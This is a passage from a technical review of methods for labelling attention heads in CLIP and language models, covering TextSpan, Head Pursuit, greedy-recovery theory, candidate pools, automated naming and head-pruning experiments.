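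The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a search can still succeed with a pool that fails it. But if the pool contains near-synonyms, ordinary outputs can make the search choose the wrong label. In the earlier example, the head wrote colour and shape independently, and TextSpan correctly chose "red" and "round". If red things instead tend to be round, eight images might give (3, 1) three times, (3, −1) once, (−3, −1) three times and (−3, 1) once. The head still writes only "red" and "round", but the variance is 9.18 along "crimson" and 9 along "red", so TextSpan chooses "crimson" first and "round" second. The first label, which is the most trusted, is wrong even though the list explains all of the variance.

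A greedy search often does much better than the theory guarantees. Tropp and colleagues built pairs of 128-dimensional signals, combining the same set of dictionary vectors with random coefficients, and ran 1,000 trials for each set size. The coherence of their dictionary was about 0.09, so the condition above covers sets of up to six vectors, and a wider condition that Tropp gives for dictionaries of this kind covers up to ten. SOMP typically recovered most of the set even when it contained 90 vectors, and Tropp and colleagues call their own bounds far too pessimistic in this case. However, their dictionary consisted of impulses and regular waves, and no two of its vectors were nearly alike. A pool of thousands of English sentences is a much harder case, so the result is only weak evidence that TextSpan finds the right sentences.

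### What theory promises about the fit

The recovery condition also assumes that a correct short list exists. The outputs of real heads vary along dozens of directions, and no five sentences reproduce them exactly. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, analyse the more modest goal of explaining as much variance as possible with k vectors, which doesn't require a correct list. They guarantee that the selected vectors explain at least a certain share of the variance that the best set of k would explain.

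The guarantee depends on how much more candidates can explain together than separately. Das and Kempe measure this with the submodularity ratio γ. For each set of candidates that could be added to a list, they divide the sum of the gains from adding each candidate alone by the gain from adding the whole set, and γ is the lowest such ratio. Suppose a head's outputs vary only along the vertical axis, with a variance of 1. "Red" alone explains none of the variance, "crimson" alone explains 0.078, and the two together explain all of it, so the ratio for this pair is 0.078. A greedy search may overlook such a pair because neither word explains much by itself.

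For a search that chooses by gain, which statisticians call forward regression, the guaranteed share is 1 − e^(−γ). That is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. For OMP it is

1 − e^(−γλ)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines among small sets of candidates. It equals 1 when all the candidates are at right angles and approaches 0 when two of them nearly coincide. "Red" and "crimson" alone bring it down to 0.04, which cuts the guarantee to less than 4%.

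TextSpan selects texts the way OMP does, so the weaker bound applies. The stronger bound is for forward regression, which is more likely to list "crimson" after "red". Das and Kempe prove both bounds for a single target. The forward regression bound extends to a whole table of head outputs, because the submodularity ratio for the summed gains is at least as large as the smallest ratio for any single output.

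Near-synonyms lower γ much less than they lower λ. They make γ small only if the outputs vary mainly along the difference between the synonyms, as in the vertical example. In tests on two real data sets and a synthetic one, Das and Kempe found candidates so strongly correlated that λ was close to zero, but γ was considerably larger. They suggest this partly explains why greedy searches work well on correlated data. Nobody appears to have computed γ for a pool of sentences and the outputs of an attention head, so the size of the guarantee for TextSpan is unknown.

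Older bounds based on coherence are of little use here. Tropp shows that if the absolute cosines between any candidate and any k others add up to at most 1/3, OMP's error is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error. For five labels the factor is about 5.6, or 31 in terms of unexplained variance. The bound is therefore informative only if the best five texts leave less than about 3% of the variance unexplained, and in a typical late head of CLIP they leave at least half.

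A good fit is easier to guarantee than correct words because the procedure confuses words with similar vectors, and substituting one for the other worsens the fit only slightly. In the original example, choosing "crimson" first would have explained 8.37 units of variance instead of 9. The loss is small because the two vectors nearly coincide, which is also why a modest correlation between colour and shape was enough to swap them. The procedure can fit the outputs well even if they don't vary along the narrow direction that separates two near-synonyms, but it needs that variation to tell the words apart.

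### Do the labels follow the first principal component?

The outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces, which a linear method can only approximate. Basile and colleagues therefore asked in their ResiDual study whether TextSpan describes a head's whole output or mostly follows its main direction. For each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP-L, they selected five descriptions from the sentence pool of Gandelsman and colleagues, first by running TextSpan on all the head's outputs and then by running OMP on a single vector, the head's first principal component.

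They then measured how similar the two sets of descriptions were. The agreement score is

Z = |sim − μ| / σ

where sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets and μ is here the average similarity between TextSpan's descriptions and the entire pool. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, specifies that σ is the standard deviation belonging to that average. A score near zero means that OMP's descriptions resemble TextSpan's no more than the average sentence in the pool does.

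Head 8 of layer 22 scored almost five standard deviations from the average, and TextSpan and OMP produced extremely similar lists for it. TextSpan's labels for this head describe photos with the letters F, V, D, T and X. Head 8 of layer 20 scored much lower. (The ResiDual article misprints it as head 20 of layer 8, which Maiorca corrects.) TextSpan's labels for it are the Galápagos Islands, Norway, "Evocative beauty", "Vibrant urban energy" and a skirt. OMP's list differed substantially, though Basile and colleagues see some broad themes in common. They conclude that the first component captures nearly everything essential about the role of some heads, while the role of others is spread over several components.

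The results for the second principal component fit this reading. Only seven of the 64 heads scored above 2, and the letter head fell to 1.84. OMP's list for that head began with two letters, followed by Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth. But the order of the components can change with the vectors used. When the researchers analysed the letter head again using the vectors for individual image patches instead of the class token, the first component yielded landscapes and technology, and letters appeared only in the second.

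The score is a limited test of the labels. Because it takes an absolute value, two unusually dissimilar lists would also score high, and one has to read the lists to rule this out. It also compares two greedy searches through the same pool, and both may well pick the same wrong synonym. The first component of a late head holds only about a tenth of the variance on average, so a high score indicates that the labels share a theme with the head's main direction, but not that they cover most of what the head writes.

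## Applying the procedure to language models

Matching pursuit needs only a table of outputs and a pool of vectors in the same space, so it isn't limited to images. However, a language model has no text encoder like CLIP's, so the pool has to come from another source.

### Where the text directions can come from

The unembedding matrix is the source of vectors that takes the least compute. In Mistral-7B, it has 32,000 rows, each the same length as a residual stream vector (4,096 numbers). It may be less useful for early layers, because what they write to the residual stream may not correspond to output tokens.

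A trained map can translate a head's output into those terms. Attention Lens (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate linear probe to every head, in the style of the tuned lens. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues object that the training takes a lot of compute and is hard to scale to models with billions of parameters. Parameter counts support this objection. Even a map from 4,096 numbers to 4,096 has about 17 million weights, so one for each of Mistral-7B's thousand or so heads would total more than twice the size of the model. A probe also learns whatever helps it predict words, which may include regularities that the model's later layers never use. The unembedding rows avoid this problem because they give the head's direct effect.

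A newer technique, J-Lens, derives its translation from the model's own computations. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a forum post, says that J-Lens requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt, and reports that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough. A backward pass calculates how one output number responds to small changes inside the network, so one pass per dimension gives a linear approximation of what the later layers do to a vector. The reviewer prefers J-Lens to the logit lens for practical use. Another forum post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, describes a case where the scores alone were misleading. J-Lens seemed to do better at seven of eleven layers in one comparison, but it had produced only nine different top tokens across all prompts, all of them generic filler. The experimenters traced these tokens to a few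 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream with extremely large values. Translating the token vectors with J-Lens before a pursuit would bring part of a head's indirect effect into its labels, though each label would still be a single token.

Directions for whole phrases could come from the model's activations on example texts. For example, one could average the activations over many texts about elections, subtract the average over other texts, and add the difference to the pool. Such a direction would describe how the model represents a subject, whether or not the model is about to output a related word. But each phrase would need its own example texts, and the activations would contain the combined output of all earlier components, most of which a given head may be unable to produce.

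The remaining option is to use another model's text space. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this in 2024 for vision models outside the CLIP family, which also lack a text encoder. They learned an alignment between the vision model and the text space. The pool can then hold full sentences again. As with Attention Lens, the label depends on a learned map, and an error in the map would look like a property of the head.

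### Head Pursuit, step by step

Basile and colleagues chose the plain unembedding matrix, so their method requires no training. For one head it works as follows:

1. Run the model on n prompts and record the vector that the head writes at every token.
2. Average these vectors within each prompt, which gives a table with n rows of 4,096 numbers.
3. Take all the rows of the unembedding matrix as the candidate pool.
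4. Run SOMP on the table with this pool.
5. Read the chosen tokens in order.

The published examples used prompts from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the first five tokens for four Mistral-7B heads next to the logit lens lists for the same heads. The names in the first column are the researchers' own.

| Head | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| L18.H27 ("Politics") | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
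| L24.H20 ("Nationality") | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L25.H14 ("Months") | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| L30.H28 ("Numbers") | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

Five months in a row are very unlikely to appear by chance in a list drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The list for L30.H28 includes the word "five" alongside four digits. The word and the digits have no characters in common, so the head's output apparently depends on a number's meaning as well as its written form.

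These four heads were hand-picked as examples of specialisation, and all are in the second half of a 32-layer model. For CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues published the lists for all 64 heads they studied, including the muddled ones. *Head Pursuit* includes no comparable set of lists for Mistral-7B, so the examples show that some heads have tidy lists but not how common such heads are.

### One logit-lens reading is one step of the pursuit

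Suppose the table has a single row, the output h of one head on one prompt. In the first round, matching pursuit has not subtracted anything yet, so it takes the dot product of h with every row of the unembedding matrix and picks the token with the largest result. The logit lens computes the same dot products and lists the tokens with the largest ones. Basile and colleagues therefore describe the logit lens as a single step of matching pursuit on a single example, and say their own method generalises it to many examples and steps.

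The match with the logit lens is close but not exact. Matching pursuit ignores the sign of the product, so it may pick a token whose score the head strongly lowers, while the logit lens lists only the highest scores. The usual logit lens also applies the model's final normalisation before the unembedding matrix, as *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes. The formulas in *Head Pursuit* omit this normalisation.

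After the first token the two methods diverge. The second token on a logit-lens list is the runner-up from the same set of products, while the pursuit applies its removal step before it chooses again. This explains the lists for L18.H27. "Vaccine", "Covid", "pandemic" and "COVID" take four of the five places under the logit lens, whereas the pursuit picks "COVID" once and moves on to the Soviet Union and American presidents. The nationality head shows the same effect, with five variations on America under the logit lens and five different adjectives under the pursuit. (The repeated entries are probably separate tokens that look alike in print, such as a word with and without a preceding space.)

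Less repetition isn't always an advantage. COVID looks out of place in the pursuit's list for L18.H27, but the logit lens suggests that the pandemic dominates what this head writes on many prompts. Both results could be correct if the pandemic accounts for most of the output and politics for much of the remainder. The variance explained by each token would settle the question, but the published list gives only the order.

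The methods also differ in how they combine scores across prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SOMP's removal step. The logit lens works on one example at a time, so Basile and colleagues took the five highest-scoring tokens for each prompt and kept the five that occurred most often. Under this rule, a token that comes fifth on most prompts beats one that comes first by a wide margin on a few. SOMP adds up the sizes of the scores, so it would tend to prefer the second token. "Breakfast" in the months list and "u" in the numbers list may appear because of this counting rule as much as because of the missing removal step. A cleaner test would rank all tokens by SOMP's first-round score and print the top five without removing anything.

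The logit lens gives the sign of a head's effect on a token's score, which the pursuit's list omits. The sign matters because some heads suppress words, for example to prevent repetition. October and February appear on both lists for L25.H14, so on many prompts this head raises the scores of months. Each of the other three heads also has at least one token that appears on both of its lists, which suggests that all four heads promote the words in their labels.

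### Starting from the concept

Basile and colleagues also start from a concept and use the pursuit to find the heads whose output relates to it. They list words for the concept, such as the names of countries, and keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix for those words. They then run SOMP on every head with this reduced matrix, typically for 50 steps, and record the share of each head's variance that the chosen tokens explain. The heads with the highest shares are the most specialised in the concept.

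The name comes first in this method, so nobody has to judge whether a list of tokens deserves one. The words can come from several sources. For toxic language, a second language model extracted offensive words from Mistral's replies. For image classification with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, the researchers used either the class names or keywords that another model wrote for each image. They used existing word lists for colours and sentiments and compiled one for quantities by hand.

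The share of variance measures what fraction of a head's output concerns the concept, not the head's total contribution to it. Suppose one head's output has a variance of 100, of which 20 lies along country names, and another's has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 lies along country names. The second head ranks higher, at 60% against 20%, although the first writes over 30 times as much variation about countries. This ranking is right for finding specialist heads. Finding the heads that supply most of the model's information about countries would require multiplying each share by the head's total variance.

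As an alternative, Basile and colleagues ranked heads by the average logit-lens score of the concept's words. A head can score highly on this measure by pushing towards country names on every prompt, even when its output hardly varies, and heads with large outputs tend to score higher. When the researchers later inverted the selected heads, the ones from this ranking were less specific to countries.

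Heads can also be ranked by how closely their output follows the model's final output in ways relevant to the task. Maiorca describes a measure from Balasubramanian and colleagues that restricts both outputs to the subspace of the task's text directions and computes the correlation between them. A specialised head whose contribution other heads cancel would score poorly, but it could still rank first by share of variance.

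The number of steps has little effect when the word list is short. For MNIST and SVHN, the class names are the ten digits, so the pool holds little more than ten tokens and the pursuit uses them all long before step 50. The greedy choices then make no difference, because the final share of variance explained depends only on the span of the whole list. With a list of several hundred words, the order of selection matters, and near-synonyms can again crowd the search. Longer lists also explain more variance just because they contain more words. This doesn't affect a ranking of heads on one concept, but it means that the share for colours can't be compared with the share for countries. An equally long list of random words would provide a baseline, but the controls in *Head Pursuit* use random heads instead.

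The rankings do show some stability. In LLaVA, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers) share 13 of their top 16 heads, a Jaccard similarity of 0.68 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The two datasets have the same class names, so only the images change. EuroSAT and RESISC45, two collections of satellite and aerial images with different class names, share nine heads with each other and none with either digit set. Traffic signs often carry numbers, but their set shares only four heads with each digit set, the same as with RESISC45, so one could not infer a link between signs and digits from the overlap alone.

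### What changes against CLIP

A single token has no context, unlike the sentences in CLIP's pool. "Turkey" can mean a country or a bird, and the model uses the same row for both.

The vocabulary also contains fragments, because tokenisers split rarer words into pieces. When Basile and colleagues built a sentiment list for Gemma3-12B, another model that accepts images, they had to restrict it to words that form a single token. Otherwise SOMP selected heads that specialise in printing individual letters, unrelated to sentiment. A split word adds its pieces to the pool, and a single-letter piece can explain much of the output of a head that writes letters. The restriction prevents this but also excludes every sentiment word that Gemma3 splits. A pool made of the full vocabulary always includes fragments, and "u" and "n" among the logit-lens tokens for the numbers head may be examples.

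*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys other ways of describing heads, two of which avoid some of these limits. MAPS (Elhelo and Geva, 2025) uses no prompts. It projects a head's weight matrices into the vocabulary to get a table of which input token leads to which output token, then uses the table to measure how strongly the head implements a relation such as country to capital. Head Pursuit would presumably give that head a list of capitals, which describes the output correctly but misses the rule. Neo and colleagues (2024) start with a neuron that promotes a particular token, find the prompts that activate it and the heads responsible, and have GPT-4 write an explanation, for instance that a head is active when the prompt contains "come and go". Such explanations can be as long as necessary, but Feldhus and Kopf note that language models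 often write summaries that are too broad.

Averaging over tokens creates a problem that did not arise with CLIP, which has a single class token. A language model predicts the next token at every position. A head may promote the names of months after "The war ended in", and the same head may help choose the answer at the end of the prompt. The average combines the two. Because the question spans many positions and the answer starts from only one, the labels from TriviaQA probably describe how a head predicts the wording of questions more than how it helps answer them.

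Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If a head raises "December" by 2 units at ten positions and lowers it by 2 at ten others, the row for that prompt has no component along "December". Using only the final position would avoid this but would ignore whatever the head does earlier. As a compromise, Basile and colleagues mention combining their method with a gradient-based technique that finds the tokens most relevant to a prediction.

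The procedure is also limited by layer depth. In CLIP, mean ablation gave a reason to label only the last four layers, but *Head Pursuit* ranks heads across the whole model with no such cut-off. An early head that prepares information for later heads may write it in a form unrelated to the unembedding rows. The pursuit will still return tokens for such a head, but the head will score low on every concept, even one for which it is essential. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a head is unimportant to a concept when the head is in an early layer.

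### Centring, scaling and projection

Basile and colleagues describe their procedure as explaining a head's variance, but their pseudocode uses the raw outputs without subtracting their average. It also uses the unembedding rows at their original lengths. One line refits with the previous round's tokens, which would make the algorithm pick the first token twice. This is evidently a slip, because the formula in the main text uses the updated list. The accompanying code may centre or rescale the data, in which case some of what follows would not apply.

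Without centring, the part of a head's output that is the same for every prompt counts towards its labels. This matters in practice because *Head Pursuit* gives a TriviaQA template that puts the same 18-word instruction before each question. In Mistral-7B, a head's output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so its outputs over the instruction are identical for all prompts. If a question is about as long as the instruction, nearly half of the outputs averaged into its row are the same for every prompt. The instruction specifies an answer in "1–3 words", and two of the labels for the numbers head are 1 and 3. If the published list was computed with this template, part of it may reflect the instruction.

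Skipping the centring would also change the ranking. In the earlier example with the outputs (10, 3), (10, −3), (11, 0) and (9, 0), a word that points along the vertical axis explains 90% of the variance but only 4% of the total squared length of the raw outputs. A head that distinguishes sharply between countries but adds a large constant to every output would therefore rank much lower without centring.

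Leaving the average in may be useful because sign inversion, the researchers' main test, reverses a head's whole output, including the constant part. A head that raises the score of colour words equally for every picture would have no variance along colour, yet inverting it could remove colour words from the captions. An uncentred ranking would find this head. Centred outputs are therefore better for identifying what a head distinguishes, and raw outputs for identifying what it promotes overall.

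A longer row raises a token's score, but once the algorithm has chosen the token, row length does not affect how much the token explains, because the refit adjusts the coefficient. Row length therefore makes no difference in a concept ranking that uses up the whole list. It does make a difference in the open search, where one can defend using the raw rows because the model itself uses them to compute its scores.

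This defence is incomplete, because the model applies the learned scale γ of its final normalisation before it multiplies by the unembedding matrix. Suppose a head writes (1, 2), and two tokens have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). Their raw products are 2 and 3, so the second token ranks first. If γ is (2, 1), the head's real contributions are proportional to 4 and 3, so the first token should rank first. Multiplying every row by γ beforehand would correct this with very little extra computation.

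The pseudocode also omits TextSpan's first step, which projects the pool onto the subspace of the head's outputs. In Mistral-7B that subspace has at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector would have only about 3% of its squared length inside it. Without the projection, an unrelated token can enter the list. For example, a head might write only along the horizontal axis, with an output of (1, 0), and the pool might contain "December" at (0.6, 0.8), "July" at (0.5, 0.87) and an unrelated token "qu" at (0, 1). "December" scores highest in the first round. Subtracting the output's projection onto "December" leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has a vertical part that the head never wrote. In the second round "July" scores about 0.10 and "qu" scores 0.48, so the list is "December, qu".

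The head has no effect on the score of "qu". The algorithm selects the token only to cancel the vertical part that came with "December". With TextSpan's projection, "qu" would have shrunk to zero before the search began, and "December" alone would have explained everything. To check a later label in a language model, one can multiply the head's original outputs by the token's row. If the products are close to zero on every prompt, the token reflects the other labels rather than the head.

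## The candidate pool, and the step from a list to a name

TextSpan and Head Pursuit can only choose labels from their pool. If no sentence in the pool mentioned blur, a head that responds to motion blur might be labelled with racing cars and waterfalls, and a reader might conclude that the head responds to sport or nature.

### Building the pool for CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool in two steps, first asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general phrases that could describe almost any photograph, each covering one characteristic. Their prompt included six examples, at least two of which later became labels: "An image with cold green tones" for L22.H10 and "Wildlife in their natural habitat" for L21.H15.

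They then prompted ChatGPT by hand for more sentences on patterns they had found in the initial result, such as colours and letters, which brought the total to 3,498. They don't say whether they saw these patterns in ChatGPT's first list or in the first labels that TextSpan chose. Many of the place names were probably added in this step too, since a request for general characteristics is unlikely to produce "Photo taken in Rioja, Spain".

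The second step matters because Gandelsman and colleagues later reported heads that specialise in colours and in letters. The extra sentences can't have created this specialisation, because if a head's output doesn't vary with the letters in a picture, letter sentences will score low however many there are. But extra sentences can make a list look purer. For example, the first five labels of L22.H8 are all letters. With only two letter sentences in the pool, at most two of those five labels could have been letters, and the head would have looked mixed. The extra sentences don't have this effect for a head that responds to a theme nobody noticed in the first step.

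A theme with many sentences in the pool also appears more often by chance. Suppose 30% of the sentences named places. If TextSpan picked labels at random, about 16% of heads, or ten of the 64 in ViT-L, would get three or more places among their first five labels. Only about one head in 400 would get five. A list made up entirely of places, like that of L21.H11, is therefore good evidence, but three places out of five may mean very little. Researchers could reduce the problem by including equal numbers of sentences on each theme, or by extending the pool with one model and reporting the labels of another.

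### Comparing four pools

Gandelsman and colleagues also ran TextSpan on ViT-L with other pools, choosing between 10 and 60 labels per head. They compared:

- the 3,498 general descriptions
- 28,767 class-specific sentences, for which they asked ChatGPT to list 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class
- the 3,498 most common English words in Google's Trillion Word Corpus
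- 3,498 random vectors that correspond to no text

For each pool, they replaced every head's output with its projection onto the chosen directions and measured how accurately CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs. The general descriptions gave higher accuracy than both the common words and the random vectors at every list length, and with 60 labels per head they preserved most of the original accuracy (72.77% against 75.25%). The class-specific sentences did better than the general ones on short lists, but about equally well at 60 labels. Their advantage on short lists could come from having eight times as many candidates, or from ChatGPT having written them for the same classes that the test used.

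The gap between the descriptions and the random vectors shows that the descriptions lie closer to the directions along which the heads vary. This comparison is most informative for short lists, because any 60 independent directions would capture nearly all of the variation.

However, the accuracy depends only on the vectors, not the sentences attached to them. If someone shuffled the 3,498 sentences among the vectors, TextSpan would choose the same vectors and reach the same accuracy, but almost every label would be wrong. The gap is therefore evidence about the pool as a whole and doesn't support any particular label.

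Random vectors also differ from sentence vectors in more than meaning. CLIP's text encoder produces vectors in a limited region of the space, presumably even for nonsense. A pool of encoded nonsense strings would be a stricter baseline because it would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of encoding.

### Keyword lists for language models

When researchers rank a language model's heads with a keyword list, the list defines the concept. If a list of countries left out most of Africa, a head that mainly writes the names of African countries would rank low. Basile and colleagues warn that incomplete or noisy lists can bias the selection towards spurious or underrepresented concepts.

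An incomplete list can still work. To find heads related to toxic language in Mistral-7B, Basile and colleagues used some of the offensive words from the model's replies and held others back. They then inverted the 32 top-ranked heads and counted the held-out words in new replies. The count fell to 72% of its original level on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web, and to 56% on a second set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies. When they inverted random heads instead, the counts were 121% and 102% of the original level. With only eight selected heads, the count on RealToxicityPrompts didn't fall. The held-out words came from the same replies as the others, so the test is weak evidence about kinds of toxic language missing from those replies.

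Noise in a list can be harder to notice. The first sentiment list for Gemma3-12B picked out heads that print single letters. Those heads really did vary along directions in the pool, so the ranking could not have revealed the mistake, and someone had to look at what the heads did to find it. Single letters are obviously wrong in a list of sentiments, but a head for a related subject, such as weather or health, could easily pass as a sentiment head.

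### From five descriptions to one name

Gandelsman and colleagues named the heads by hand because they wanted to switch off all the heads concerned with location. Naming by hand is feasible for 64 heads, but two people may name the same list differently, and someone who needs location heads may be inclined to find them.

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) automated this step for six CLIP models. They named five heads by hand, gave ChatGPT those lists and names as examples, and had it name the remaining heads. ChatGPT received only the texts, without images or information about how much variance each text explained or how much of its vector took part in the match, so a strong first label and a weak fifth label could influence the name equally.

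Madasu and colleagues then checked the names by hand. Their association score, the share of heads for which at least three of the five descriptions match the name, ranged from 14.5% to 56.2%. It was highest for ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, the model that Gandelsman and colleagues had studied. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a name. It was lower in the larger models (0.34 and 0.36) than in the smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54), which they take as a sign that larger models are easier to interpret. But the score also depends on how broad the names are. If ChatGPT had called one head "greys" and another "warm colours" instead of calling both "colors", entanglement would have fallen without any change in the model.

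### The Concept Consistency Score

Three of the four researchers later replaced the manual check with an automatic one. In *Pruning the Paradox*, they present the Concept Consistency Score (CCS), which they compute for each head as follows:

1. Take the first five TextSpan descriptions.
2. Have ChatGPT name the property they share, again with five hand-labelled examples in the prompt.
3. Ask GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet whether each description matches the name.
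4. Count the descriptions that all three models accept.

The score runs from 0 to 5. The researchers call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low. Between 16.7% and 32.8% of the heads in the last four layers scored 5, depending on the model.

To check the language models used as judges, one of the researchers assessed 100 descriptions from three models. The researcher and the judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using language models to decide whether a text fits a name. It doesn't test whether the head responds to the property, because neither the researcher nor the judges needed to look at what the head does.

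The share of heads scoring 3, 4 or 5 is the same quantity as the association score in the earlier manual check. For the same six models, it is between 63% and 84%, far above the earlier range, even though a description now needs three votes. For ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, it rose from 17% to 77%. ChatGPT may have chosen broader names the second time, or the language models may have been more lenient than the people. Either way, the share of "consistent" heads depends heavily on who names and judges them.

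### What happened when the researchers pruned heads

The researchers then disabled all the high-scoring heads by setting their attention weights to zero, and separately did the same for the low-scoring heads. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on Food-101, a set of pictures of dishes. B models are smaller than L models, and the last part of each model's name gives its training data.

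| Model | Heads scoring 5 | Heads scoring 0–1 | CIFAR-10 loss, high / low | Food-101 loss, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 of 48 | 4 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 10.6 / 1.9 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 of 48 | 8 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 3.5 / 0.9 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 of 48 | 4 | 14.2 / 1.7 | 12.4 / 1.4 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 13 of 48 | 6 | 3.9 / 7.4 | 19.1 / 5.2 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 of 64 | 11 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 2.3 / 0.3 |
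| ViT-L-14, LAION | 21 of 64 | 3 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 4.6 / 0.7 |

*Pruning the Paradox* reports that pruning high-scoring heads consistently lowers accuracy and that pruning low-scoring heads has minimal effect. On Food-101, pruning the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy more than pruning the low-scoring ones in all six models. On CIFAR-10, it clearly did so in only three, and in ViT-B-16 LAION, pruning the six low-scoring heads lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as pruning the thirteen high-scoring ones.

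The groups also differ in size. In ViT-L-14 LAION, the researchers removed 21 high-scoring heads but only three low-scoring ones, and the loss per head on Food-101 was about 0.22 points in both groups. They therefore ran a fairer comparison, removing equally many random heads from outside the high-scoring group and averaging over five draws, and found that removing the high-scoring heads still caused a larger loss.

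This control doesn't match the heads by layer. In ViT-B-16 OpenAI, the model with the largest loss on CIFAR-10, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer. Ten random heads from the rest would include only one or two from that layer on average. If heads in the last layer affect the output more than earlier ones, removing them would cause a larger loss whatever their labels. Basile and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing their random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Setting a head to zero also removes its average output, which mean ablation would keep. Removing a head with a large average output could therefore cause a large loss even if the variation in its output hardly mattered.

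A test with specific concepts gives better evidence for the names. On Country-211, where the model must identify the country where a photograph was taken, pruning the location heads of ViT-B-16 OpenAI lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%. Pruning heads with unrelated names had little effect. Pruning all ten high-scoring heads, only one of which is called "Locations" in the published list for this model, lowered accuracy to 10.7%, so location heads account for most of that loss. In ViT-B-32, pruning object heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, against 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads. This result is less convincing because both versions of the model have more high-scoring object heads than location or colour heads.

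The researchers also argue that high-scoring heads amplify social bias. They gave the models neutral prompts for 104 occupations and measured how unevenly the matching photographs represented people by race and gender. On the FairFace dataset, pruning the high-scoring heads reduced the racial skew from 64.6 to 55.6 in ViT-B-16 OpenAI but raised it slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8, in ViT-L-14 OpenAI. The researchers report no bias results for pruning low-scoring or random heads, so the reductions might come from removing heads in general.

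### When a consistent list has the wrong name

A head can score 5 because its name is so broad that it fits any description. In ViT-L-14 LAION, L21.H5 scored 5 under the name "Descriptive". Gandelsman and colleagues' list for this head describes an inquisitive facial expression, artwork with typographic patterns, a big object, a reflective landscape and a burst of motion. The entries have little in common except that they describe pictures, which is true of every sentence in the pool. Four of the 21 high-scoring heads in this model have names of this kind ("Descriptions", "Descriptive" or "Visual").

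For other mixed lists, ChatGPT chose names such as "Diverse" or "Varied". These names describe the list as a whole, so no single description is likely to match them. Two equally mixed lists can therefore score 5 and 0 depending on which word ChatGPT picks. Six of the eleven low-scoring heads in ViT-L-14 OpenAI are called "Diverse" or "Diversity".

Specific names can score lower than names too broad to be informative. Of the nine heads that Gandelsman and colleagues present as clear examples in their summary table, only five scored 5. Their "Colors" head, L22.H11, is missing from the published lists of high, moderate and low scores, so it must have scored 2 or 4. Perhaps one of the judges did not accept "Minimalist white backdrop" as a colour. As a baseline, naming and scoring random sets of five sentences from the pool would show how often broad naming alone produces a 5.

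A specific name that fits all five descriptions can still be wrong if the candidate pool doesn't include the property the head responds to. If a head that responds to blue skies received five sentences about beaches, the judges would all accept "Beaches", and the score would be 5. Testing the head on pictures of blue skies over cities would reveal the error, but the score is calculated without using pictures.

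The score is better at catching names based on a single item. ChatGPT called L21.H6 "Professions", although its list contains Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, urban street fashion, an animal trainer and a leg. Only the trainer is a profession, and the head scored low. Without such a check, people can easily interpret a head on the basis of one matching word.

Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection*, interpreted lists without a consistency score. They adapted CLIP to find defects in products and abnormalities in medical images by giving each of several hundred heads an adjustable weight, starting at 1. After training, they compared the TextSpan lists for heads whose weights had risen with the lists for the other heads. They describe the amplified heads as specialising in colour, texture, spatial structure and size. The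 other heads' lists contained place names such as "korea" and "missouri", brands such as "nokia", websites such as "ebay", and abstract words such as "overall".

Some of these suppressed heads also had colour words among the place names. Someone looking for heads that detect discoloured parts could pick one of them because of that match, even though training had not increased its weight. Such matches can easily occur by chance. If 2% of the words in a pool were related to defects, about 10% of random five-word lists would contain at least one such word, or roughly 23 of every 240 lists, with one list per head.

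Jeong and colleagues attribute the unrelated words to noise that CLIP picked up from its web training data, and conclude that the learned weights filter it out. The candidate pool could also be responsible. Words such as "aol", "ebay" and "psp" look like entries in a frequency list of web text, similar to the common-word pool of Gandelsman and colleagues. Few words in such a list describe anything visible, so TextSpan could easily assign a brand or website name to a head that has no good match. Poor matches are also more likely here because most of the weighted heads lie before CLIP's last four layers. Running TextSpan on the same heads with the general image descriptions would help separate the two explanations, because "ebay" could no longer be chosen merely for lack of a better match.

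## Labelling finer units than a whole head

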